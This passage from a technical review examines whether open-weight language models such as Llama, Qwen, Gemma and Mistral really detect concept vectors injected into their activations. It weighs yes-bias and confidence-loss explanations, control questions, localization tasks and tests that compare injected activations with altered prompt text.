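A rise in the yes–no gap shows that an injection changed the model's answer, but not that the model noticed the injection. The same vector might raise the gap for any question, including "Is the Earth flat?" If it does, a "Yes" to the question about injected thoughts is no evidence of detection. Several researchers argue that this general push toward "yes" explains most apparent detection in open models.

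Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the wider problem causal bypassing. Hahami and colleagues use the term for an intervention that causes an accurate-looking report without going through the state the report describes. A bread vector can do this by making the word "bread" more likely, which is the weakness of naming scores, or by making "Yes" more likely. Either way, the report is true and depends on the injection, so it meets Lindsey's criteria of accuracy and grounding. Agastya Sridharan points out in *Introspection or entropy?* that a thermometer also meets these criteria, since its reading is accurate and depends on the state of its sensor.

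### A push and a pull

An injection could affect every yes-or-no question in two simple ways. It could add a fixed amount to the gap, which is a push toward "Yes":

g′ = g + c

Or it could shrink the gap, which makes the model less certain of whatever it would have answered:

g′ = k · g, with k between 0 and 1

The table applies both to three questions with invented starting gaps, and adds a model that detects the injection and is otherwise undisturbed.

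| Question | No injection | Push (c = 3) | Pull toward zero (k = 0.5) | Detection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | −2 | −2.5 | +1 |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | −9 | −6 | −12 |
| Is the Earth round? | +12 | +15 | +6 | +12 |

The gap for the detection question rises in all three cases, so that question alone can't distinguish them. "Is the Earth flat?" distinguishes detection from the other two. "Is the Earth round?" distinguishes a push from a pull, because a push makes the model surer of its "Yes" and a pull makes it less sure.

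Multiplying a negative gap by k leaves it negative, so on a question the model initially answers "No", the pull can raise the probability of "Yes" toward 50% but never past it.

### How counting answers can hide the effect

Lindsey checked for a general push toward "yes" by injecting concepts into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 while asking questions whose answer is plainly no. The models did not say yes more often. But he counted answers, and that count depends heavily on the size of the gap between "yes" and "no" before the injection.

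An injection that moves the gap from −8 to −4 raises P(yes) from 0.03% to 1.8%, while one that moves it from −2 to +2 raises P(yes) from 12% to 88%. Suppose a model starts at −8 on the control question about the shape of the Earth and at −2 on the question about injected thoughts, and an injection raises both gaps by four. A researcher who counts "yes" answers would see a large effect on detection and almost none on the control. Comparing the changes in the gap would show that the injection shifted both equally.

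### Mistral 22B and Llama 3.1 8B

Victor Godet made that comparison in November 2025, in *Introspection or confusion?*, mainly on a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. He told the model he was testing its sensitivity to its internal activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought, yes or no. At the last token of the prompt, he added a vector equal to the difference between the model's activations for a greeting in capitals and for the same greeting in normal type. As a control he asked, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

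Without an injection, the model always answered no. As the strength increased, the gaps for both questions rose along similar curves until both answers flipped. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes when asked about an injected thought and no when asked whether 1+1=3, which would look like detection if one only counted answers. The results for the two questions also matched when Godet varied the layer, either alone or together with the strength. Random vectors had a similar effect, and so did injections into Qwen and Llama models with as few as 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

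Godet's setup makes detection harder than Lindsey's does. He injects the vector at the token where the model chooses its answer, so the model has no earlier injected token to look back at. His prompt also doesn't explain what an injected thought is, and Opus 4.1 almost never showed awareness of the injected concept without that explanation. Godet writes that his experiments have no bearing on larger models.

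A reader who repeated the test on Gemma 2 models, with Lindsey's prompt and the word recipe, got mixed results. The detection and control curves separated for "sandwich" but were harder to tell apart for "water". In the 27-billion-parameter version, injecting "logic" at strength 2 moved the detection gap toward "Yes" while the control gap stayed below its starting value. The reader chose these examples by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs, but they suggest that testing only one vector, as Godet did, could miss an effect that other vectors would show.

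Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly". They injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens and asked the model whether it had detected one there. They ran 4,000 trials, one for each combination of ten concepts, ten sentences, eight layers and five injection strengths.

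The researchers counted a detection whenever an injection raised the model's gap above −3.96, its value without an injection. On this measure the model scored 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5, compared with 50% for guessing. But the injection raised the gap by 3.19 on average, to about −0.8, so the model would still usually answer no.

At the same layer and strength, the gap for factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection and factual shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The net signal, the detection shift minus the factual shift, averaged −0.01 with a spread of 0.03. So this experiment leaves no evidence that the model treated the question about injection differently from the factual questions.

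The two shifts are closer than one would expect from unrelated questions. In Sridharan's data on 14 models they often differ by several units, so an independent run on Llama 3.1 8B would be useful. The direction of the shifts also changes with depth. At layer 0 both gaps rose, by 1.65 and 1.66 on average over the five strengths. From layer 8 on, both fell by between 0.1 and 0.4. This moved the detection gap further from zero, whereas a pull toward zero would have moved it closer.

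The null result applies only to the yes-or-no question. The same model could often pick out which of ten sentences had received an injection, so the injection did leave information that the model could use.

### Sridharan's detection-minus-factual score

Sridharan injects 50 concepts into each of his 14 models, which belong to the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. He gives each model Lindsey's explanation, then asks, "Did you detect an injected thought? Respond with only YES or NO." For the control he keeps the injection and asks a question such as "Is the Earth flat?" instead. He reads the gap at the first token of the answer and computes

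score = rise in the detection gap − rise in the factual gap

If the detection gap goes from −8 to −3 and the factual gap from −10 to −6, the score is 5 − 4 = +1. A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score, and a general disturbance should leave the score near zero.

Sridharan reports a mean score of +0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to +0.163) and a median of −0.032. But individual models had large scores in both directions: +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 for Llama-3B, −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. He calls the result mixed but largely deflationary.

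The mean is weak evidence of no effect, because large positive and negative scores cancel. The interval is also too narrow for a sample of 14 models. Those four scores alone imply a standard deviation of at least 1.8 across models, which would put the margin of error for a typical model at about 1 either way. A margin of 0.15 is possible only if the calculation treats each model's many concepts or trials as independent observations. The interval therefore describes the average of these 14 models and is of little use for predicting how another model would behave.

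To find a simpler property that would predict the shifts, Sridharan plotted each question's shift against its gap without an injection. The questions with the most confident "No" moved furthest toward "Yes". He concludes that an injection pulls the gap toward zero and makes the model less certain, so a "Yes" to the detection question comes from lost confidence in "No".

If he is right, his score is flawed because it compares gaps that start at different distances from zero. Qwen-32B's detection gap started at −2.4 and rose by 0.72, which is 30% of the distance to zero. Its factual gap started at −8.9 and rose by 3.55, or 40%. The resulting score of −2.83 makes the model look much less sensitive to the injection question than to plain facts, but if the detection gap had also covered 40% of the distance, it would have risen by only 0.24 more. Some of the large positive scores may have the opposite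 cause, a detection gap that started further from zero than the factual one.

A vector that damages the model so badly that its answer no longer depends on the question would also produce large shifts on questions the model was confident about and small shifts on questions it was unsure about. The plot therefore doesn't prove that the injection shrinks every gap by a common factor. For detection, the useful comparison is between the question about injected thoughts and factual questions with the same starting gap.

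### The mismatch test

In his second experiment, Sridharan tells the model that he may have injected a thought about a certain word, such as "oceans", and asks whether it detected a thought about oceans. In the matching condition, he injects the oceans vector. In the mismatched condition, he injects the vector for a different concept, such as masquerades, chosen from the five whose vectors are least similar in direction to the oceans vector. He then subtracts the shift in the mismatched condition from the shift in the matching one.

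None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. For most of them, the number of concepts with a positive difference, out of 50, was close to chance. So when a model moved toward "Yes", it moved about equally whether or not the question named the right concept.

Sridharan takes this as direct evidence that the models fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation. The argument counts against a claim that the model knows which thought it has. But a model that could tell only that something is unusual would also say yes to both versions, so the argument doesn't rule out that ability, which is exactly what Lederman and Mahowald attribute to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The mismatch test therefore can't distinguish a model that detects an injection without access to its content from one whose yes answers come from a general disturbance.

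The null result is also hard to reconcile with the cache experiment, where Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picked some injected concepts from a shuffled list almost every time. The two experiments use different models and tasks. Choosing from a list lets the model compare nine candidates, whereas the mismatch test depends on a faint difference between concepts affecting a single "Yes". Averaging over depths may also hide a difference, since one that exists at only one of the seven depths he tests would be seven times smaller in the average.

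### The inversion test

The third experiment reverses the questions to distinguish a push toward "Yes" from a pull toward zero. The detection question becomes "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", so a model that detects the injection should move toward "No". The factual questions are replaced with ones whose answer is obviously "Yes", such as "Is the Earth round?" A push toward "Yes" would raise the gaps on these factual questions, and a pull toward zero would lower them.

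Averages over all concepts, depths and strengths gave every combination:

| Model | "Was this a control trial?" | Obvious "Yes" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-235B | Toward "No" | Toward "No" |
| Gemma-1B | Toward "Yes" | Toward "Yes" |
| Qwen-14B | Toward "Yes" | Toward "No" |
| Mistral-123B | Toward "No" | Toward "Yes" |

Qwen-235B shows why the factual questions are necessary. Its answer to the detection question moved in the right direction, but its answers about plain facts moved the same way, so the first shift is not good evidence of detection. Gemma-1B fits a push toward "Yes". Qwen-14B became less sure of plain facts, as such a push predicts, but also more likely to say that nothing had been injected. Mistral-123B comes closest to what a detecting model should do, because its detection answer moved toward "No" while the injection moved its factual answers toward "Yes". However,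 Sridharan lists it among the noisy results, and one model out of 14 could show this pattern by chance.

The pattern is clearer when the questions are examined separately. Sridharan again plotted shifts against starting gaps and found that large positive gaps fell and large negative gaps rose. This held when he combined the original and inverted questions. He suspects the exceptions come from the inverted detection question, which mentions a control trial and may confuse some models about the setup.

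He doesn't know why injection would pull gaps toward zero. The vector may move the residual stream outside the range that later layers normally handle, or it may make words related to the concept more likely and so indirectly disturb the other answers. Its effect may also differ between early and late layers. He tested only yes-or-no questions, so his results don't show whether injection makes models less certain in general, for instance on multiple-choice questions.

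### Does leaving the injection on cause the problem?

Vogel, whose team ran the cache experiment, pointed out in the comments under *Introspection or entropy?* that Sridharan's code adds the vector at every position after the starting point, including the positions where the model answers. In her experiments the vector is removed before the model reads the question. She argues that continuous injection adds a lot of noise unrelated to the concept and makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything.

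The difference is real, but Lindsey also keeps the injection on through the reply, so Sridharan tested the method he set out to test. Two other results limit how much the difference can explain. Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before Qwen3-235B replied, and its detection rate hardly changed. Hahami and colleagues injected only at one sentence, before the question, and still found no net signal in Llama 3.1 8B, though removing the vector early may reduce the noise.

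The control questions in the cache experiment are more informative than Vogel's objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked 34 questions unrelated to injection, of four kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | Largest shift in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with an obvious "No" and 8 with an obvious "Yes" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| 6 with no settled answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
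| 4 that people often get wrong | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Detection question | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

The tiny shifts on obvious questions are measured in probability, so they don't rule out a general push toward "yes". With the document that argues for AI introspection, the injection raised the detection gap by about 4.4, from −4.8 to −0.4. If it also added 4.4 to the gap on a factual question that starts at −11, P(yes) would rise from 0.002% to 0.14%, which is within the limit in the table.

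The unsettled questions rule out a uniform push. They start near 50%, where the probability is most sensitive, so adding 4.4 to the gap would take them to about 99%, but they moved by 8 points at most. The obvious questions rule out a pull toward zero, which would leave the unsettled ones in place. Moving the detection gap from −4.8 to −0.4 shrinks it to about a twelfth of its size. The same shrinkage would bring a factual gap of −11 to about −0.9 and raise P(yes) to nearly 30%, but P(yes) barely moved on those questions.

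A push toward "yes" that is stronger for some kinds of question could still fit the results. Under several prompts, the questions about common misconceptions shifted more than the detection question did, which suggests such an effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty, and concede that their controls can't definitively establish introspection.

### Detection above the 50% ceiling

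Gemma3-27B provides separate evidence against the pull toward zero. A pull caused by lost confidence alone can't raise P(yes) above 50%, yet Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time, with no false positives.

A push toward "Yes" that varies between concepts could explain the detections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues against this with the swap test and with the finding that opposite vectors can both cause a detection, which a single yes-like direction could not do. The base version of Gemma provides another check. It claimed a detection on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. Even a small push should visibly change a rate this close to 50%, since one logit would raise it from 42% to about 67%. The rate barely changed, so injecting a concept vector doesn't by itself push a Gemma network toward "Yes". The instruct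 model may still have acquired such a tendency in post-training.

Gemma's instruct version also showed no general push toward "yes" in Sridharan's test. In the models he calls Gemma-27B and Qwen-8B, answers moved strongly toward "No" on questions where "Yes" was obviously correct. That is compatible with a pull on factual questions, but because of the ceiling, something else must explain Gemma's frequent and confident detections.

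### Hands, faces and a cow

Lederman and Mahowald ran the most varied controls, on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They began with 20 plain questions and injected each model's ten best-detected concepts at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 injected trials per question. For most questions that a model answered "No" without an injection, the "Yes" rate with an injection was below 1%. But Llama said yes to "Do snakes have eyelids?" 11.2% of the time, and Qwen said yes to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" 22.7% of the time, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple".

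They also used the logit lens to measure the gap between "Yes" and "No" inside the model, which answers the objection about counting. On these questions, injection mostly lowered "Yes" relative to "No" or left the ratio unchanged. But when the models denied an injected thought, this ratio was far above its level without an injection.

With injections, the "Yes" rate fell on the few questions that a model had answered "Yes" without one. Qwen's rate fell to 51.5% on whether household fires can destroy diamonds and to 54.0% on whether it can remember previous conversations. Llama's fell to 30.1% on the diamond question, below the 50% at which a pull toward even odds would stop. The researchers asked each question only once without an injection, so the true starting rates are uncertain. But if injection has a general effect in these two models, it seems to favour "No", so a general push toward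 "Yes" can't explain their detections.

The next controls keep the wording of the injection prompt but change its subject. In one, the researcher claims he can give the model the feeling of having hands and says he will do so on half of the trials. With a concept injected at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel. In other versions, the researcher asks about visual images, touch or seeing his face. In the most absurd one, he asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen never said yes to this without an injection, but did so in 16.3% of coherent trials with one. At these layers, Qwen claimed to have injected thoughts in roughly 30% to 60% of trials, more often than it said yes to any of these control questions.

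So the wording of the prompt produces some false claims that plain factual questions don't reveal. It is unclear how many of Qwen's detections this explains, because some of the false claims may also come from noticing something unusual. If the model can tell that something is unusual but not what it is, and a researcher says he may have given it hands, "Yes" is a reasonable guess about the cause. Subtracting 29% from the detection rate would then remove real detections along with the bias. The cow is a better control, since nothing unusual in Qwen's own state is relevant to a cow.

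In a further control, Qwen and Llama read a transcript of an injection experiment on another model and judged whether that model had received an injection. They had no evidence that it had, so they should have said no. At many layers, an injected model said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so Lederman and Mahowald doubt first-person reports at those layers. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, Qwen said yes clearly more often about itself than about the other model.

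In an earlier version of the paper, they took that advantage as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state, but they have since withdrawn the claim. The transcript prompt is much longer than the original, and when they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, its detection rate at early layers also dropped, so length had caused much of the difference. They then tried a short prompt about another model, called "Chat". The rate of false claims was well above the rate with the long prompt but often below the first-person rate. They say this still gives some support for direct access, but they trust the evidence less because the results depend so much on wording.

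### Controls for a new experiment

A new experiment should report how much the gap changes, at every layer and strength, for the detection question and for a few dozen control questions. The controls should have many different starting gaps on both sides of zero, including several close to the detection question's. The researcher can then fit a line that predicts each control's shift from its starting gap and measure how far the detection question's shift lies above that line. If controls that start at −5 typically rise by 1 to 3 units, a detection gap that also starts at −5 would stand out if it rose by 6 but not if it rose by 2.5.

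Control questions about plain facts won't reveal a bias toward "yes" that comes from the prompt. To test for that, the researcher also needs a question about an injection in another model, asked in a prompt of the same length, and a reversed question, to which a model that detects the injection should answer "no". Both should be run with the injection on throughout and with the injection removed before the question. Random vectors with a realistic spread are also useful.

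*Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a harder requirement, that a model can tell a change to its activations from a matched change to the input text. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the paper shows that models which reproduce detection can't do this reliably. Passing the test would support the claim that a model detects something about its own state. A model that fails might still be detecting unusual input of any kind, which is more than a bias toward "Yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tried this test.

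Yes-or-no detection in Llama 3.1 8B and in Godet's Mistral model fails the simplest of these controls. Sridharan's results on 14 models provide no consistent evidence either way until someone compares questions with matched starting gaps. A bias toward "Yes" cannot explain Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's choice of concepts from a shuffled list, because the answer is a digit, but the lasting effect of the vector may still favour the right item. The pull toward zero does not explain Gemma's detections, and the evidence from opposite vectors makes a single push toward "Yes" unlikely.

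Qwen3-235B's detections at layers 20 to 35 hold up under the factual controls and partly under the stricter ones, by a margin that depends on the wording. There is less evidence for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in these experiments. It passed the factual questions, but Lederman and Mahowald ran most of their other controls on Qwen, so there are no comparable Llama rates for hands and cows.

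## Asking where the injection was instead of whether there was one

Injecting a concept can push a model toward answering "yes" in general. To avoid this problem, some researchers tell the model that one of several sentences contains an injected thought and ask which one. Llama 3.1 8B can often answer correctly, even though its yes-or-no answers showed only the general push. Researchers disagree about whether it has noticed an injection or whether one sentence just seems odd to it.

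### Why a push toward "yes" can't raise the score

In a localization task, the prompt lists N numbered sentences, the researcher injects a concept vector at the tokens of one of them, and the model answers with a number. Write z₁ to z_N for the logits of the N numbers. If only these numbers compete for the next token, the probability of number j is

P(j) = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_N))

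Adding the same amount c to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor e^c appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator and cancels out. Shrinking every logit toward zero by the same factor makes the model less certain but doesn't change how it ranks the numbers. Neither change indicates which sentence to choose.

An injection could still favour one number. For example, a vector for "triangle" might raise the logit of "3" wherever the researcher injects it. Researchers therefore run each trial N times with the same sentences and vector, injecting into a different sentence each time. A model whose answer doesn't depend on the injection's location gives the same number every time, so it is right exactly once and scores 1/N.

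*Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025) uses five sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly" and "She reads a book quietly". Its prompt explains injected thoughts in nearly the same words as Lindsey's. Godet also writes the start of the model's reply, which claims a detection and ends with "It is located in SENTENCE", so the next token is the model's answer.

Here is one such trial with invented numbers. Suppose the logits of "1" to "5" are 2.5, 5, 4, 1.5 and 0.5 without an injection, so the model prefers "2", and an injection adds 3 to the logit of the injected sentence's number.

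| Injected sentence | Logits of "1" to "5" | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5, 5, 4, 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5, 8, 4, 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.5, 5, 7, 1.5, 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5, 5, 4, 4.5, 0.5 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 2.5, 5, 4, 1.5, 3.5 | 2 | No |

The model scores 60%, compared with 20% for guessing. The injection had the same effect in all five runs, but the model's preference for "2" hid it in the last two. A preference for certain positions can therefore lower a model's score, but it can't raise the score of a model that can't locate injections. The same is true of garbled processing, so researchers don't need a grader to check whether replies are coherent. Each answer also takes only one pass through the model.

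### Results in small models

Godet tested a range of open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. He drew the sentences from a list of 100 and the concept from a set of 50 vectors. He injected it a quarter of the way through each model at strength 10 and collected 500 answers per model. Accuracy rose above chance at about 1 billion parameters and improved with size.

Godet also tried every layer of Gemma3-27B, with 50 answers per layer, and reached 98% accuracy at layer 18 of 62. Although this is the best of 62 layers, luck can't explain about 49 correct answers out of 50 when guessing would give 10. Layer 18 is much earlier than layer 37, where Gemma did best at reporting and naming a concept. Godet suggests that locating an injection, once the researcher has supplied the "Yes", may work differently from reporting one in words.

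Hahami and colleagues made the task harder for Llama 3.1 8B by using ten sentences, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They tested ten concepts at 11 layers and seven strengths. The model chose the sentence with the injection 88% of the time when they injected at layer 2 and strength 5, 76% at layer 3 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. Some concepts were easier than others, and the vectors for "origami" at layer 0 and "recursion" at layer 2 gave perfect scores over 50 trials.

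When the injection was at layer 11 or later, accuracy was at or below chance, possibly because the model needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a five-sentence version with the injection at layer 2, the researchers used the logit lens to read which sentence the model favoured at each layer. The favoured sentence was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They attribute the result partly to attention heads, which carry information about the disturbance to the last token, and partly to the network's tendency to dampen the disturbance over later layers.

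The choice of strength may also contribute. Hahami and colleagues use the same strengths, 2 to 20, at every layer, and these may disturb later layers relatively less, since the residual stream often has a larger norm there.

### Comparing two strengths

In their second task, Hahami and colleagues inject the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask the model which injection is stronger. They then swap the strengths and ask again. Before scoring, they subtract the model's usual preference between "1" and "2", measured without an injection.

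Suppose the sentences are "The door opens slowly" and "The squirrel gathers nuts", and the injection strengths are 7 and 3. Without an injection, the logit of "1" is 0.8 higher than the logit of "2". With the stronger injection in sentence 1, the difference rises to 1.9, which is 1.1 above its usual value, so the answer counts as correct. When the strengths are swapped, the difference falls to 0.3, which is 0.5 below its usual value and also counts as correct. If the injections favoured "1" regardless of which sentence had the stronger one, the difference would rise both times, and the model would be right once and wrong once, for a score of 50%.

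The example also shows a weakness in the scoring, which measures only whether the injection pushed the model toward the right answer. The difference stayed above zero in both halves, so the model would have answered "1" both times and been wrong after the swap.

On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B reached 83% for strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. Each figure covers 600 judgments, so the margin of error is a few points. The model did better with strengths 3 and 7 than with 3 and 5, which suggests its response grows with the size of the difference. At layers 15 to 30 it averaged 47%, which is about chance.

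A uniform push toward "yes" can't explain either result. But the same model showed no net signal on the yes-or-no question, even for injections at layers 0 and 4, which are close to the layers where it located injections well.

### Letting the model answer "none"

In both localization tests above, the researcher writes the claim of detection into the reply, so the model can't say that it notices nothing. Zou and colleagues allow that answer. Their prompt lists ten labeled tokens, and the model must give the label of the token that received an injection or answer "none". They inject at a single token instead of a whole sentence, and "none" counts as wrong on an injected trial. Making the model more likely to report a position could reduce "none" answers, but it wouldn't help the model choose the right label.

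They tested three kinds of label (digits, letters and number words), each in its usual order and in random order. When the digits are shuffled, the third token in the list might be labeled 7, and the model must answer "7" if the injection was at that token. A model that only associates the third position with the digit 3 would fail.

The table averages the three kinds of label.

| Model | Located, labels in order | Located, labels shuffled | Located, overall | Correct "none" on clean trials, overall |
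|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 31.0% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.9% | 53.0% | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, even with shuffled labels. Shuffling lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 8 points, and Llama's and Gemma's by about 26 each. Part of the drop may come from having to look up the label, which is a separate skill from locating the injection.

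The "none" answers are less reliable. Each of the six label settings has only 30 clean prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by more than 3 percentage points. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" on only 4 of its 30 clean prompts and named a position on the other 26. It located 35.7% of injections in that setting, but it almost always claimed there was one. With digits in order, it located 71.6%, which is closer to what Hahami and colleagues found for the same model.

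These scores cover only concepts that each model located well in calibration. Zou and colleagues injected every eligible English word in the vocabulary into three lists of tokens, retested the 3,000 best-located words on 30 lists, and kept the top 300. They drew the 100 concepts for the table from those 300. This selection suits a study of mechanism, which needs clear successes to analyze, but it makes the percentages a poor estimate of how often a model locates injections in general.

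The chosen layers were very early, at layer 3 of 36 in Qwen and layer 0 in Llama and Gemma. Zou and colleagues scale strength by the length of the residual stream, so the early peak doesn't come from a fixed strength becoming relatively weaker with depth. The best strength for Llama was 6, so the vector added at layer 0 is six times as long as the stream it joins. If the two are roughly at right angles, their sum points almost entirely along the concept vector (a cosine of 6/√37, or about 0.99). Later layers then receive something close to a new token in that place, so changing the activations differs little from changing the input.

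### What the controls rule out

Zou and colleagues tested whether the size of the disturbance was enough for the models to locate it. They replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same length and ran 180,000 trials per model. Qwen gave the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in 0%. The models named a position at all about as often as they did on clean prompts. The researchers conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not merely to the presence of an injection.

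The contrast between concepts and random directions is less sharp than it looks, because the concepts were the best 300 from a large vocabulary, whereas the researchers didn't screen the random directions. A fair comparison would inject unscreened concepts, or search several thousand random directions for the best ones. Like the noise controls, random directions also have only small components along the few directions that a model may respond to.

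Llama and Qwen also seem to have had some information about where random directions were injected, though they seldom named a position. Llama named one in 24.9% of these trials and was right in 6.7%, so about 27% of the positions it named were correct. Qwen named one in 3.4% and was right in 0.8%, so about 25% were correct. Each direction was injected at all ten positions, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the injection would be right about 10% of the time when it named one. Gemma had no information about where these directions were injected.

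In the second control, the researchers injected nothing and replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept's word or a random word. Across all label settings, the models chose the replaced token between 0.9% and 11.1% of the time, and they did not consistently choose the concept's word more often than a random one. Injecting "bread" at one position is therefore not equivalent to putting the word "bread" there.

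But a new word hardly stands out in a list of ten unrelated tokens, because every item is already arbitrary. The control rules out the word's meaning as the cue. It doesn't show how the models would respond to a plainly abnormal token.

### Does the model only pick the odd sentence?

A model might find the injected sentence by picking the strangest one, without detecting any change in its activations. A reader of Godet's post tested this on Qwen 2.5 14B by keeping the injections and changing the question. The reader ran 100 trials per question, each with five sentences, so chance is 20%.

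| Question | Share of answers naming the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| Where is the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which is most concrete? | 1.0% |

The reader pointed to the vectors, which come from pairs that run from specific to general, such as dog to animal and fire to light. Adding such a vector may just make a sentence seem more abstract. When the last question asked for the most concrete sentence, the model almost never chose the injected one, which supports this explanation.

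Godet replied that the result confirmed, for him, that the model has some introspective awareness, because it makes sense that a model would perceive an injected thought as more abstract or as standing out. Another reader had worried that an injection might make the model name the injected sentence whatever the question. To test this, Godet asked the model which sentence it preferred, and it chose the injected one about as often as chance would predict.

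That reply addresses the tagging worry, and the table is stronger evidence against it, since the model's answers clearly depend on the question. But this doesn't show that the model distinguishes an injected thought from an abstract sentence. If an injection changes what a sentence seems to mean, the model can find the most abstract sentence by ordinary reading and give it as the answer to both questions. It would help to reverse the vectors so that they run from general to specific. The injected sentence should then no longer be the most abstract, and the researcher could see whether the model still picks it when asked about an injection.

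Another reader took the opposite approach to the objection, changing the text of one sentence, injecting nothing, and asking the usual question about an injected thought.

| What differs about one sentence | Qwen 2.5 14B chooses it | Gemma3-27B chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injection, normal text | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Typos | 100% | 100% |
| Gibberish | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| All capitals | 92.2% | 84.6% |
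| Translated into French | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Nothing | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Both models treated a misspelled sentence as at least as good a sign of an injected thought as an actual injection. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high accuracy must reflect introspection, though the results are informal and other researchers should repeat them.

The reader then injected a concept into one sentence, altered another, and asked the model which one had the injection. When the altered sentence had typos, the model chose it 93.8% of the time and the injected one 6.1%. Warning the model that one sentence might be an unusual-looking decoy hardly helped (92.5% and 7.3%). When the altered sentence was in French, the model chose the injected one 60.1% of the time and the French one 36.6%. So the model treats an injection as one kind of oddness among others, weaker than typos and somewhat stronger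 than a change of language.

Forcing a choice may have contributed, because the prompt states that one sentence contains an injected thought, and a typo is a reasonable guess when the model has no better evidence. But this can't explain why the model preferred the typos when a real injection was also present.

The strength comparison faces the same objection, since the sentence with the stronger injection presumably also looks odder. Localization shows that information about an injection's location reaches the model's answer. To show that the model treats the injection as a change in its own state, researchers have to compare it with a change in the text.

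### Changed activations against changed text

*Can LLMs Introspect?* distinguishes between a model detecting that its activations were altered and a model detecting only that its current state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, and accuracy can't show which one the model is tracking. Even a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the residual stream exceeds a threshold could score well.

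The researchers add a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they inject nothing. Instead, a passage before the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and must bring it into every response. In one version of the test, the model can answer only that the researcher injected a thought or did nothing. The other version also allows the answer that the researcher manipulated the prompt. The researchers test five open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters with 32 concepts, and search for the layer and strength at which each model does best.

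When given two options, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections on many gaslight trials, where only the text was changed. Gemma3-27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials and 10.9% of the injected trials, but on 48.5% of the gaslight trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

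With three options, no model reliably told the two kinds of change apart. Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two prompts gave these answers:

| What the researcher did | "Nothing" | "Injected a thought" | "Manipulated the prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama split its answers almost evenly between the two kinds of tampering. The researchers conclude that Llama's reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

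Llama may still have a little information about the source of the irregularity, though far too little to rely on. Among its answers in the table that reported either kind of tampering, 52% named an injection when there had been one, compared with 38% when the prompt had been changed and 34% when the researcher had done nothing.

The gaslight rows also raise a doubt about the test. On those trials the manipulation is written at the start of the prompt, so a model could identify it by reading, without access to its own states. Llama did so only 27.7% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. If Llama missed an instruction to be obsessed with sushi, it may not have understood the question. In that case, its failure to tell the two interventions apart would be weaker evidence about what it can detect internally.

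The results mean that we can't infer from a model's success at two-way detection that it monitors its hidden states. The researchers don't claim that the models lack introspective capacities, and they add that success on the three-way test wouldn't establish introspection in the strong sense either.

### A null result with other kinds of intervention

All the tests so far add a vector to the stream. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tests whether models can report other changes. The study covers eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters from seven developers. While a model works on a question from an existing benchmark, Ferrara alters its activations, for instance by zeroing part of them or replacing them, and then asks it whether its computation changed. In matched "sham" runs, he asks the same thing without altering anything.

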